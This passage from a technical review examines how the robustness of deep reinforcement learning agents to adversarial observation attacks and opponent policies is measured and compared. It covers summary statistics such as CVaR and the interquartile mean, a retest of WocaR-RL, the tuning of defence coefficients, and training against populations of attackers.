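The fraction is the probability that $r_{(i)}$ is the lowest return among the $m$ attackers. For agent A, $E_m$ is 3610 with one attacker, 3220 with two and 2830 with three. Agent A is therefore the better choice if the opponent trains one or two attackers, and agent B is better if the opponent trains more. $E_m$ is easier to apply than CVaR because a tester can estimate how many attackers an opponent could train but has no similar way to choose $\alpha$.

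On Walker2d, an opponent who trained 10 random attackers from the suite would have at most about a 20 percent chance of pushing the SA-Reg agent below 2155. With 60 attackers, the chance could be as high as 73 percent. SA-Reg's higher CVaR is therefore weak evidence of robustness against an opponent who can train a few dozen attackers.

### How the suite changes the score

Adding attackers can lower the minimum but never raise it, so minima from suites of different sizes aren't comparable. A tester who tries three of the ten attackers on agent A has a 70 percent chance of missing the harmful one and reporting 4000, while a tester who tries all ten will report 100. $E_m$ partly solves this problem, because the tester with the larger suite can use it to calculate the average minimum for a smaller suite. The comparison is fair only if both suites draw on the same attack families and settings.

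Noise also lowers the minimum. Suppose all 2328 attackers had the same effect on the Radial agent on HalfCheetah, whose returns had a standard deviation of about 536 between episodes. With 1000 episodes per attacker, the lowest of the 2328 averages would still be roughly 60 points below the true average, and with 50 episodes, roughly 260 points below. Noise alone could therefore explain this agent's entire 26-point drop under attack.

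CVaR is less noisy because it averages over several attackers, but it rises when the suite contains more useless ones. Suppose the tester adds ten attackers under which agent A still earns 4000 and agent B still earns 3000. CVaR at 0.2 now averages the four lowest of 20 returns, and agent A's CVaR rises from 2050 to 3025. Agent A overtakes agent B, although neither agent has changed and the harmful attacker is still in the suite. The mean and $E_m$ rise too. Any wide grid includes some useless configurations, and their number depends on where the tester set its limits.

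The mix of families has a similar effect. If only a few RS attackers can harm an agent, the much larger number of PA-AD attackers in the 2026 suite dilutes their effect on a pooled CVaR. Calculating CVaR for each family and reporting the lowest figure would avoid this.

A tester could also average a fixed number of the lowest returns, such as ten. Useless attackers don't raise that figure, but like the minimum, it falls as the suite grows. Since every summary depends on the suite, it makes sense to publish all the returns so that other researchers can calculate the summary they need.

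### What the average over episodes can hide

Each return in that list is already an average over episodes. The interquartile mean that Andam and colleagues use leaves out the lowest and highest quarters, which makes sense if extreme values are accidents that reveal little about the agent. But in a robustness test, the lowest returns often come from successful attacks.

Suppose an attacker makes a robot fall in a fifth of the episodes, and the robot earns 100 when it falls and 4000 when it doesn't. The ordinary mean is 3220, but the interquartile mean is 4000, as if the attack had no effect, because it discards the lowest quarter of episodes, which includes every fall. Taking the minimum or CVaR over attackers afterwards doesn't recover the discarded falls.

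Using the interquartile mean instead of the ordinary mean may have affected a published ranking. In their companion paper, Andam and colleagues report that RaC-Radial, one of their new methods, did best on Walker2d. Its agent's lowest interquartile mean was 4644, compared with 4444 for an agent trained with WocaR-RL and the SA-Reg penalty. But under the strongest RS attacker, the RaC-Radial agent's returns had an interquartile mean of 4849 and a standard deviation of 2002. The agent scored 5585 without attack, so most of that spread probably comes from very low returns. For example, the figures would fit a return of 4849 in 77 percent of episodes and 100 in the other 23 percent, which would give an ordinary mean of about 3750. The WocaR-RL agent's standard deviation under the strongest RS attacker was only 842, and the same calculation gives it a mean of about 4270. The WocaR-RL agent might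 therefore rank first by the ordinary mean.

The interquartile mean can also make an agent look worse. The SA-Reg agent on Walker2d scored 401 under its strongest attacker, with a standard deviation of 2097. If it fell early in 84 percent of episodes and walked normally in the rest, its ordinary mean would be about 1300. The definition of worst-case return uses the ordinary mean, so the lowest interquartile mean may not be an upper bound on that return, even without measurement error.

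Andam and colleagues could easily check these guesses against their saved episode returns. It would be most useful to add the ordinary mean and the share of episodes in which the robot fell for the strongest few attackers.

### What a lower score in a retest proves

When a later test gives a defence a lower score, the attackers may have improved, or the tested agent may differ from the original one. WocaR-RL shows how hard it can be to tell which. The table gives the lowest return under any attack in the original paper by Liang and colleagues and in the tests of Andam and colleagues, who trained new agents with and without the SA-Reg penalty:

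| Task | Original (2022) | Retest without SA-Reg | Retest with SA-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4269 | −89 | 4397 |
| Hopper | 2390 | 596 | 1151 |
| Walker2d | 2722 | 185 | 4444 |

The last column matters because the complete method of Liang and colleagues also includes such a penalty. Without that column, they would appear to have greatly overstated their method's robustness. Their worst-case critic, the network that estimates returns under attack, is of little use without the penalty. If a small shift in the observation can change the agent's action a lot, the attacker has many harmful actions to choose from, and the critic's estimates will be low whichever action the agent prefers. Liang and colleagues therefore added the penalty and weighted it more heavily in states where a bad action would greatly reduce the return.

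Andam and colleagues left the penalty out on purpose, so their result of −89 applies to one component of WocaR-RL and can't refute a claim about the complete method.

The two studies also differ in other ways:

| | Original (2022) | Retest (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's network | One layer of 64 units, with memory | Two layers of 64 units, without memory |
| Agent reported | One of medium performance out of 30 | The best one under the full suite |
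| RS attackers | 30 | 432 |
| SA-RL attackers | 100 | 600 |
| PA-AD attackers | 100 | 1296 |
| Episodes per attacker | 50 | 1000 |
| Average over episodes | Ordinary mean | Interquartile mean |

The two implementations of WocaR-RL also differ. According to Andam and colleagues, the public code uses a shift of 0.01 on every task to calculate which actions an attacker could induce, while their version increases the shift during training up to the full budget, 0.15 on HalfCheetah. They also report that the public code omits the weights on the penalty, although Liang and colleagues present an experiment in which these weights improved robustness.

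With so many differences, the drop can't be attributed to the larger suite alone. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the agents trained with the SA-Reg penalty scored higher under the larger suite, which had about ten times as many learned attackers, than the original agents had under the smaller one. Radial's score on HalfCheetah also rose, from 2674 in the tests of Liang and colleagues to 4028 in 2026. Adding attackers can't raise the same agent's minimum score, so differences between the agents or in the measurement must have outweighed the effect of the larger suite.

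Hopper is the only task where the original score might be too high, because the retested agent kept only about half as much return even with the penalty. The different network, code or training settings could also explain that result. Finding out would require attacking the original 2022 agents with the new suite. A much lower score would show that the original attacks had failed to expose a serious weakness, but it would disprove only a claim that the original score was close to the worst case. This test is difficult because, as Andam and colleagues point out, agents saved with the older code load only in that code and depend on an outdated version of the simulated tasks.

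The retest is stronger evidence against a narrower claim, that the worst-case critic made the decisive contribution to WocaR-RL's robustness. Liang and colleagues concluded this after training WocaR-RL without the penalty and finding it less robust than the full method but still better than SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA. In the 2026 tests, WocaR-RL without the penalty scored lowest of the six defences on all three tasks. The differences in network and code still matter, but the two studies at least tested similar versions of the method.

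In their companion paper, Andam and colleagues give a theoretical argument for combining WocaR-RL with SA-Reg. Let $G$ be the return that an agent with policy $\pi$ loses under the best attacker. They prove that

$$G \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)\right] + 2\alpha^R\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)\right]$$

where the averages are over the states and actions of the agent without attack. The quantity $A_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)$ is how much more return action $a$ brings than the attacked agent gets on average from state $s$, if the attack continues afterwards. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)$ measures how much the attack changes the agent's action probabilities, and $\alpha^R$ is a constant. The first term corresponds to WocaR-RL's own loss and the second to the SA-Reg penalty.

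However, a standard identity in the paper's appendix implies that the first term equals $-G$. Adding $G$ to both sides and dividing by two gives $G \le \alpha^R\,\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)]$, which is the paper's bound for SA-Reg alone. The theorem therefore supports the penalty but gives no additional reason to use WocaR-RL's own term. This fits the poor results without the penalty, although it doesn't prove that the critic is useless in practice.

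### What a robustness claim has to state

A reader needs the following information to interpret a robustness score:

- What the attacker can change (here, only the agent's observations) and what it knows.
- The attack budget. In the tests of Andam and colleagues with RS on Walker2d, the SA-Reg agent kept 803 at a budget of 0.05 and the Radial agent 543. At 0.1, SA-Reg kept only 107 and Radial 476, so their order reversed. Advis fell from 3190 to 910.
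- The attack families and every setting the tester tried. The number of attackers alone doesn't show whether the search covered useful settings.
- Whether the tester trained and tuned the attackers against this agent or reused settings that had worked against another.
- The number of random seeds for the attackers and for the agents, and how the tester chose the reported agent. The best agent from a large search and a typical agent from 30 training runs support different claims about a defence.
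- How the tester summarised the results, both over episodes and over attackers.

Here is a badly scoped claim based on the Walker2d results:

> Advis makes agents robust to adversarial attacks, with a worst-case return of 2155 on Walker2d.

This generalises from one agent to a whole method and from three attack families to all attacks. It also gives no budget, and it presents the lowest return found as if it were the lowest possible. A well-scoped claim is longer:

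> On Walker2d, the strongest of 2328 attackers lowered the interquartile mean return of one Advis agent from 4627 to 2155 over 1000 episodes, shifting each normalised reading by at most 0.05 at every step. The attackers came from 776 listed configurations of RS, SA-RL and PA-AD, with three seeds each, and all were trained against this agent. The agent was selected for its results under the same suite.

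To claim that Advis is more robust than SA-Reg as a method, a tester would also need to train several agents independently for each defence and run the same search for attackers against every agent. An abstract may be too short for all these details, but it can at least use "lowest return found" instead of "worst-case return" and give the number of attackers and the budget.

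## Do a defence's own training settings carry over to other tasks and attackers?

A fair comparison of defences also needs good training settings for each defence, since a badly tuned one can look worse than it is. The best settings often differ between tasks, and the best setting for one task may fail badly on another, though a moderate setting can still do fairly well on several. There is much less evidence on whether settings that work against one attacker also work against others.

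### How the defences include robustness in training

SA-Reg, Radial, WocaR-RL and Advis all train the agent on a sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \kappa\, L_{\mathrm{robust}}$$

Training is meant to minimise the sum, so the robustness coefficient $\kappa$ determines how much ordinary return the agent gives up for a lower robustness loss. The four defences differ in the second term of the sum.

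SA-Reg penalises the largest change in the agent's behaviour that a permitted observation can cause:

$$L_{\mathrm{SA}} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_{\hat{s} \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\right)\right]$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. For the normal distributions used in MuJoCo, the MAD attack maximises twice this divergence.

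Radial changes the PPO loss itself. PPO multiplies the advantage $A_t$, an estimate of how much better an action was than the average in that state, by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Radial puts a pessimistic probability $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ into that ratio:

$$L_{\mathrm{Radial}} = -\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(r_t^{\mathrm{wc}} A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t^{\mathrm{wc}}, 1 \pm c)\, A_t\right)\right], \quad r_t^{\mathrm{wc}} = \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

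Here $c$ is PPO's clip range. For a good action, $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the lowest probability that the attack budget might allow, and for a bad action it is the highest. Radial gets these limits from convex relaxation, which calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's output for a range of inputs.

WocaR-RL keeps the ordinary ratio but replaces $A_t$ with its critic's estimate of the return under attack. The complete method also adds the SA-Reg penalty and has two coefficients to tune.

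Advis uses Radial's pessimistic probabilities but follows them through an episode. It multiplies the ratios of successive actions to get a weight for everything that happened up to step $t$:

$$\rho_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_k|s_k)}$$

Weighting the recorded rewards in this way gives an estimate $\hat{J}_{\mathrm{wc}}$ of the return under attack. The robustness loss is either $-\hat{J}_{\mathrm{wc}}$, the squared difference between $J$ and $\hat{J}_{\mathrm{wc}}$, or that difference counted only when the attack lowers the return. Products of many ratios are unstable. If every ratio is 0.95, the weight after 200 steps is about 0.00004, so the rewards at that point hardly count. Andam and colleagues therefore calculate the estimate over short windows of an episode and mostly use versions that divide by the sum of the weights.

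SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA have no robustness loss. They repeat two steps:

1. With the agent fixed, the attacker falsifies its observations, receives the negative of its reward and learns from the result.
2. With the attacker fixed, the agent acts on the false observations and learns from them with the ordinary PPO loss.

Here the training attacker's settings take the place of the coefficient. If the attacker learns too slowly, the agent trains against something close to random noise.

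### Too little and too much

A small example shows what the coefficient does and why its best value depends on the task. Suppose the agent observes one number $s$ and takes an action that is normally distributed around $ws$. The best ordinary policy has $w = 1$, and other values cost $(1-w)^2$. An attacker can shift the observation by $\epsilon$ and therefore the mean action by $w\epsilon$. If the action has standard deviation $\sigma$, the total loss with SA-Reg is

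$$(1-w)^2 + \kappa\,\frac{w^2\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

and its minimum lies at

$$w = \frac{1}{1+c}, \quad c = \frac{\kappa\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With $c = 0.01$, the agent reacts to its observation almost as strongly as without a defence, so the penalty has little effect. With $c = 9$, $w$ falls to 0.1 and the agent barely reacts at all. An attacker can't do much to such an agent, but the robot can't walk because it doesn't respond enough to its own posture.

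The coefficient $\kappa$ appears in $c$ only together with the budget and the randomness of the actions. Suppose tuning $\kappa$ at Walker2d's budget of 0.05 gives $c = 1$ and $w = 0.5$. At HalfCheetah's budget of 0.15, the same $\kappa$ gives $c = 9$. The penalty also becomes four times as strong if the standard deviation of the actions halves during training. Real tasks differ in many more ways, so there is little reason to expect one coefficient to suit them all.

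The attacks used in training must also be neither too strong nor too weak. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. If an attacker hides all information while the agent is on the bridge, the agent cannot learn to cross. It gets no reward to learn from and may learn to avoid the bridge. If the attacks are too weak, the agent never has to change its behaviour. The right strength can differ between states, because an attack that makes the bridge impossible to cross does little harm in an open area.

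A common compromise is to start training with weak attacks. For all six defences, Andam and colleagues raised the attack budget from zero to its full size over the first 75 percent of training. They say this schedule was important for the SA-ATLA agent to converge, although the original implementation didn't use one. Training length also matters. They left out another defence, ACoE, because it didn't converge within the 2 million training steps they gave every method.

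### Good on one task, poor on another

The clearest numbers concern the tolerance of the RaC methods, the share of return that an agent may lose under attack. Andam and colleagues tried three tolerances and attacked the resulting agents with RS:

| Task | Method | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4476 | 4435 | 4802 |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-Radial | 888 | 4680 | 3769 |
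| Hopper | RaC-SA | 1057 | 1226 | 610 |
| Hopper | RaC-Radial | 1396 | 1526 | 1151 |
| Walker2d | RaC-SA | 4858 | 4564 | 1679 |
| Walker2d | RaC-Radial | 4849 | 4783 | 3599 |

For RaC-SA, each task has a different best tolerance. Tuning on HalfCheetah would select 50 percent, which scores 1679 on Walker2d instead of 4858. For RaC-Radial, 10 percent is best on Walker2d but does very badly on HalfCheetah. A tolerance of 20 percent, however, always scores within 367 points of the best value in its row. As with attacker settings, the best setting can differ between tasks even when one shared setting would lose fairly few points.

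The table relies on RS alone. It also seems to describe a single agent in each entry, so some of the differences may come from luck in training. The score of 888 in particular is hard to explain by the tolerance alone, since a stricter limit on losses should make an agent more robust. The RS scores in the paper's main results match the best entry in every row, so Andam and colleagues evidently chose the tolerance separately for each task. Their main results show what RaC can do with such tuning, rather than with one setting for all tasks.

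Similarly, none of Advis's three robustness losses was the best in every environment, and Andam and colleagues conclude that users need to tune the choice of loss as well.

A result from a different kind of robustness points the same way. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, studied robots whose mass and friction change, while their observations stay correct. One of the methods they tested was domain randomisation, which varies such properties at random during training. They used the same ranges for Ant and HalfCheetah, scaling mass by 0.5 to 1.5 and friction by 0.1 to 0.9. Averaged over combinations from these ranges, the agents earned the following returns:

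| Task | Ordinary PPO | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6336 | 6743 |
| HalfCheetah | 5659 | 3864 |

Domain randomisation was the best method in the comparison on Ant, but on HalfCheetah it did much worse than ordinary training, even when tested on the conditions it had trained on. The HalfCheetah agent had learned to do well at low friction but did badly elsewhere. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method on HalfCheetah too.

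### A setting that adapts to the state

Settings seem to carry over better if they describe the effect of an attack instead of its size. Schott and colleagues adjust the strength of the training attacks in every state so that a fixed share $\alpha$ of the achievable return remains within reach. Let $Q^*$ be the best possible return from a state and action without attack, and $Q^*_{\mathrm{wc}}$ the best possible return under the strongest attack. An attack is allowed if an agent adapted to it could still earn at least

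$$Q^*_{\mathrm{wc}} + \alpha\,(Q^* - Q^*_{\mathrm{wc}})$$

If these two returns are 1000 and 200, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 allows only attacks under which the agent can still earn at least 680. This permits only weak attacks on the bridge, but strong ones in the open. In practice, nobody knows the best possible returns, so a critic estimates what a slowly updated copy of the agent would earn at various attack strengths. The program then finds the largest of 40 candidate strengths that meets the condition, and draws the actual strength at random, usually below that value.

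The parameter also determines how cautious the agent becomes. Roughly, the agent prefers a safer route if the gain in worst-case return is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in normal return. At $\alpha = 0.6$, it gives up 100 points of normal return only for a worst-case gain of more than 150.

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, starting from an agent that already walked well and training it for another 30 million steps. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well when tested at about the same strength, but not when the attack was much weaker or stronger. Training with random strengths gave broader but lower robustness. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well over the whole range of strengths. The agent with the best value, 0.6, beat those trained with random strengths at every strength tested. The researchers report the same tendencies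 with other attack methods.

This is limited evidence that a good setting can carry over between attackers. The main tests used the same kind of attack as training, a single gradient step against a critic, rather than a suite of attackers trained and tuned against each finished agent. Each setting had three training runs. The method also has two maximum strengths to choose, and Schott and colleagues picked the pair that did best on HalfCheetah. It remains unclear whether 0.6 would be a good value on Hopper or Walker2d.

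### Choosing settings when the attacker may be weak

Vinitsky and colleagues point out that choosing the settings with the highest return, as one can in ordinary reinforcement learning, doesn't work when an agent trains against an attacker. A high return may mean that the agent is robust or that its attacker learned badly, while a low return may mean that the attacker is strong or that the agent is poor. Choosing the highest return may therefore select settings that prevent the attacker from learning well, such as a learning rate at which it learns nothing.

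Their solution borrows from supervised learning, where researchers tune a model on one set of data and report its performance on another. It has three stages:

1. A validation suite consists of simulators with different mass and friction. For Hopper, both vary from 0.7 to 1.3 times the normal value. The settings with the highest mean return on this suite win.
2. With these settings, Vinitsky and colleagues train ten agents from different seeds and report their average, not the best of them.
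3. A test suite of eight further tasks plays no part in the choice. In these tasks, some parts of the body have the highest friction from the validation range and the others the lowest.

The validation tasks are the same for every agent and involve no training, so a high score on them can't be the result of a badly trained attacker. But choosing between two methods by validation score can still pick the less robust one. On Hopper, agents trained against a single attacker averaged 1094 on the validation suite, slightly less than the 1182 of ordinary PPO agents, but they averaged 913 on the test suite, nearly twice the 472 of the PPO agents.

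Andam and colleagues used the same attackers to choose the agents and to produce the results they report. They do avoid the worst form of this overlap, because the attackers in the suite are new ones trained against the finished agent, not those used in its training.

Splitting the seeds could reduce the bias from this selection without any new computation. Each attacker configuration has three seeds, so two could be used to choose the agent and the third to compare the defences. The lowest return over all three seeds would still be the best estimate of the chosen agent's worst case. The split would remove only the effect of lucky seeds, but not the bias from a weakness that appears only with attacker settings outside the grid, since none of the three seeds would reveal it.

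### Unequal searches

The more agents a researcher can choose from, the more both skill and luck improve the best result, so a comparison is fair only if every defence gets a similar search. In the Advis paper, the searches differ in size. The grid descriptions don't make clear whether an agent's networks always share a learning rate or whether the search varied the rates separately. These are the numbers of settings under both readings, counting a value that appears twice in a list only once:

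| Defence | Shared learning rates | Separate learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 24 | 72 |
| Radial | 24 | 72 |
| WocaR-RL | 36 | 324 |
| SA-ATLA | 48 | 288 |
| PA-ATLA | 24 | 144 |
| Advis | 135 | 135 |

Advis has separate lists for its two learning rates, so its number is the same in both columns. It had by far the largest search under the first reading, but a smaller one than WocaR-RL and the two ATLA methods under the second. Either way, it had about two to six times as many settings as SA-Reg and Radial, the methods most similar to it. If the search also covered the three losses and the three ways of calculating the weights, Advis had 1215 settings.

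To estimate how much luck this could add, suppose all agents are equally robust and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 200. With three training seeds per setting, SA-Reg has at least 72 agents and Advis has 405. If all of them went through the full test, the best SA-Reg agent would score about 480 points above the average and the best Advis agent about 590. That difference of 110 points is larger than Advis's 83-point lead over Radial on HalfCheetah, but much smaller than its leads over the next best defence on Hopper (441) and Walker2d (531). A larger search also finds agents that really are better, and this could matter more than luck.

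The range of settings searched matters as well as their number. The largest coefficient tried for SA-Reg was 0.1. Andam and colleagues don't list the settings of the agents they selected, but their example command for training SA-Reg on HalfCheetah uses 0.1. If that was the best value in the search, a larger one might have worked better.

The search used the same grid of coefficients for Radial, from 0.001 to 0.1, although Radial's loss has a very different scale. In the sum given above, even the largest coefficient gives Radial's robustness loss only 9 percent of the total weight. The original Radial code multiplies the ordinary loss by $\kappa$ and the robustness loss by $1-\kappa$, so the same grid would give the robustness loss 90 to 99.9 percent. The new software offers both options, and the paper doesn't specify which the tests used. Either way, the search tried nothing between 9 and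 90 percent, which may have put Radial at a disadvantage.

Advis collected its experience from five copies of the simulator at once, while the other defences used two. Advis therefore trained on larger batches, and its grid contains higher learning rates to match. This difference in training is unrelated to the idea behind Advis, though it didn't give Advis more data, since every defence had the same 2 million steps.

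### The same setting in different code

A coefficient may not even carry over between two implementations of the same defence. SA-Reg needs an estimate of the largest change in behaviour that an attacker could cause, and there are several ways to compute one. Convex relaxation gives an upper bound, while a gradient search finds one harmful observation and may underestimate the maximum. Andam and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate during the same training run and found a huge gap between convex relaxation and a ten-step search with random noise. The same coefficient $\kappa$ therefore gives a much stronger penalty with convex relaxation than with the ten-step search. Power iteration, another search method, gave a better estimate than the ten-step search in a single step.

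The error in the public SA-Reg code described earlier has a similar effect. Early in training, the faulty search finds almost no change in behaviour, so the agent receives almost no penalty, whatever the coefficient $\kappa$. A researcher who tuned $\kappa$ with the faulty code may have compensated with a larger value, which could be too large for the corrected code. Because later projects built on this code, the problem may affect the published settings of several defences.

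The code for other defences also differs from the papers that describe them. Radial's public code calculates the loss with the lowest, highest and current probability of each action and uses the most pessimistic result, while the paper's formula uses only one of the extremes. WocaR-RL's code omits the weights on its penalty. When a defence does poorly in a new implementation, it can be hard to tell whether the idea, the settings or the code is responsible.

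### Letting training choose the coefficient

Since the best coefficient varies, Andam and colleagues propose learning it. They make robustness a constraint instead of a penalty. Training maximises the ordinary return while requiring that the attack reduce the agent's return by at most $\Delta_{\max}$. With a tolerance of 20 percent, $\Delta_{\max}$ is 20 percent of the agent's current return.

A standard way to solve such problems is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price for violating the constraint. The agent maximises $J(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - \Delta_{\max})$, where $C(\pi)$ is an upper bound on the loss from an attack. A fixed robustness coefficient corresponds to a multiplier that never changes. The RaC methods instead update it after each batch of experience:

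$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \nu\,(C(\pi) - \Delta_{\max})\right)$$

Here $\nu$ is the multiplier's learning rate. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and $\nu$ is 0.0001. If the bound exceeds the tolerated loss by 500 points, $\lambda$ rises to 0.25, and if it is 500 points below, $\lambda$ falls to 0.15. The weight on robustness therefore rises only while the agent isn't robust enough. RaC-SA takes its bound from SA-Reg, and RaC-Radial uses one that combines Radial with SA-Reg. RaC-Mono instead constrains the worst-case return not to fall from one update to the next.

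The results are mixed. These are the lowest returns under all three attack families, with each learned coefficient next to its closest counterpart with a fixed one:

| Task | SA-Reg | RaC-SA | Radial + SA-Reg | RaC-Radial | WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | RaC-Mono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3796 | 4802 | 4614 | 3728 | 4397 | 4670 |
| Hopper | 1129 | 1074 | 1054 | 1487 | 1151 | 1157 |
| Walker2d | 401 | 3866 | 3977 | 4644 | 4444 | 1603 |

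The learned version does better in six of the nine comparisons, although one of these is practically a tie. RaC-SA gains 3465 points over SA-Reg on Walker2d, but RaC-Mono loses 2841 points on the same task and RaC-Radial loses 886 on HalfCheetah. The extra computation is small, with RaC-SA taking 2.5 hours to train and SA-Reg 2.2.

RaC-SA learns the coefficient but still needs tuning. The search for SA-Reg covered four coefficients, while the search for RaC-SA covered three tolerances, four learning rates for the multiplier and four upper limits on it, or 48 combinations. Counting the other settings, RaC-SA had six times as many possible combinations as SA-Reg, if Andam and colleagues tried them all together. This larger search may explain part of RaC-SA's advantage.

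It is also unclear how much the multiplier adapts in practice, because the bound $C(\pi)$ is extremely loose. For RaC-SA it is

$$C(\pi) = \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)\right]$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a single step and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the change in the action probabilities under attack, lies between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction equals $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$. The discounted return is at most $100\,R_{\max}$, so a tolerance of 20 percent allows a loss of at most $20\,R_{\max}$. The agent satisfies the constraint only if the average of $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is no more than 0.001, which means that the attack hardly changes its behaviour at all. Even if the program used the undiscounted return over 1000 steps, the limit would be only 0.01.

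Few useful agents are likely to meet such a condition. If an agent doesn't, the multiplier would rise quickly to its upper limit and stay there, and RaC-SA would in effect have a fixed coefficient that Andam and colleagues chose from four values. The tolerance would matter little, so the large differences in the tolerance table would come mostly from luck or other settings. The table is weak evidence against this, because the 50 percent tolerance has the lowest score in four of its six rows. A record of how the multiplier changed during training would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report one.

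If the multiplier does stay at its limit, the gains over SA-Reg could come from how the method rescales gradients. At every update, Andam and colleagues rescale the robustness gradient to the same length as the return gradient before multiplying it by $\lambda$. With a multiplier of 0.1, the robustness gradient is then always a tenth as long as the return gradient, whatever the budget, the size of the rewards or the randomness of the actions. This would solve the problem in the small example above, where the strength of the penalty changed with the task although the coefficient didn't. Training RaC-SA with the same rescaling but a constant multiplier could show whether the gains depend on adapting the multiplier.

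## Does training against one attacker protect against others?

Training against one attacker usually protects an agent well against that attacker, but a new attacker trained against the finished agent often still beats it. For example, the PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d was trained with an attacker similar to PA-AD, but it lost far more return under RS than under PA-AD. Training against more attackers helps on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

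Most direct experiments on this question use attackers that act in the environment, such as by pushing the robot's body or playing against the agent in a game. These attacks change the true state but leave the agent's readings correct. An agent can avoid harm from a false reading by ignoring it, but a push moves the robot however the agent uses its observations. The limits on the attacker also differ, since a push has a maximum force and an opponent in a game only has to follow the rules. As in SA-RL, the attacker learns in an environment that includes the fixed agent.

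### Pushing a robot off balance

In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, the attacker adds its own action to the agent's. Each component of the agent's action lies between −1 and 1, and each component of the attacker's lies between −0.25 and 0.25.

They use the example of a robot walking east in a side wind to explain the weakness of training against a single attacker. If the attacker's wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops or turns. Adding random noise to the wind doesn't solve this, because the gusts cancel out on average. The robot has to learn that a strong, steady wind may come from either side, which requires at least two attackers.

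Their method therefore trains $n$ attackers that start from different random weights. Each episode uses one of them, drawn at random. The agent learns from every episode and each attacker only from its own. The aim is

$$\max_\theta \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi_\theta, \bar{\pi}_{\phi_i})$$

where $\theta$ are the agent's weights, $\phi_i$ are the weights of attacker $i$, and $J$ is the agent's return against that attacker.

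Vinitsky and colleagues first tested agents against attackers from other training runs. Agents trained against one attacker did well against their own attacker but very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three attackers did well against both their own and those from other runs. The single-attacker agents' failure is strong evidence of a weakness, but the three-attacker agents' success is weaker evidence of robustness, because the attackers from other runs had not trained against them. Each of the three attackers also had only about a third of the training experience that a single attacker gets, so they may have been weak.

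The second test used the eight friction tasks described earlier, which the training attackers can't imitate exactly. These are the average returns:

| Task | Ordinary PPO | 1 attacker | 3 attackers | 5 attackers | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

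Training against several attackers worked clearly better than training against one on Hopper, somewhat better on HalfCheetah and no better on Ant. Domain randomisation did best on Hopper and Ant but failed on HalfCheetah with its original friction range.

The Hopper averages combine very different results. On five of the eight tests, training against one attacker raised the return from about 420 to between 1140 and 1200, and training against three raised it to between 2080 and 2240. On the other three, all the agents trained against attackers scored between 490 and 610, no better than ordinary PPO agents. Training against more attackers thus strengthened the protection that one attacker gave, but didn't extend it to more of the tests. Domain randomisation scored between 1560 and 1710 on all eight, so it is the safer choice when the condition isn't known in advance.

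Training against more attackers isn't always better. On Hopper, the return in the friction tests rose as the number of attackers increased to three, then tended to decline with more. Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total amount of experience constant, and they suspect that when there are many attackers, each one trains too little.

### Retraining against an opponent

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that play games between two simulated robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The attacker controlled the blocker and trained with PPO against a fixed runner. It never learned to stand up, but fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker won 86 percent of the games, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker, although it trained for less than 3 percent as many steps as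 the runner.

The runner loses because of what it observes, even though its readings are correct. When Gleave and colleagues replaced its readings of the blocker's position with constant values, it won 99 percent of its games against the same attacker. But this is a poor defence, since the runner then lost 78 percent of its games against a normal blocker.

They then retrained the runner in two ways, against the attacker alone and against a random mix of the attacker and a normal blocker. Either way, the attacker's win rate fell to about 10 percent. The runner trained only against the attacker could no longer play well against a normal blocker. The runner trained on the mix did better but still lost 57 percent of its games against a normal blocker, up from 48 percent before retraining.

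New attackers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original attacker had before the retraining. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner. They also beat the original runner, so it had at least one weakness that the first attacker hadn't exploited. Gleave and colleagues see some progress, because the new attackers had to make physical contact to win.

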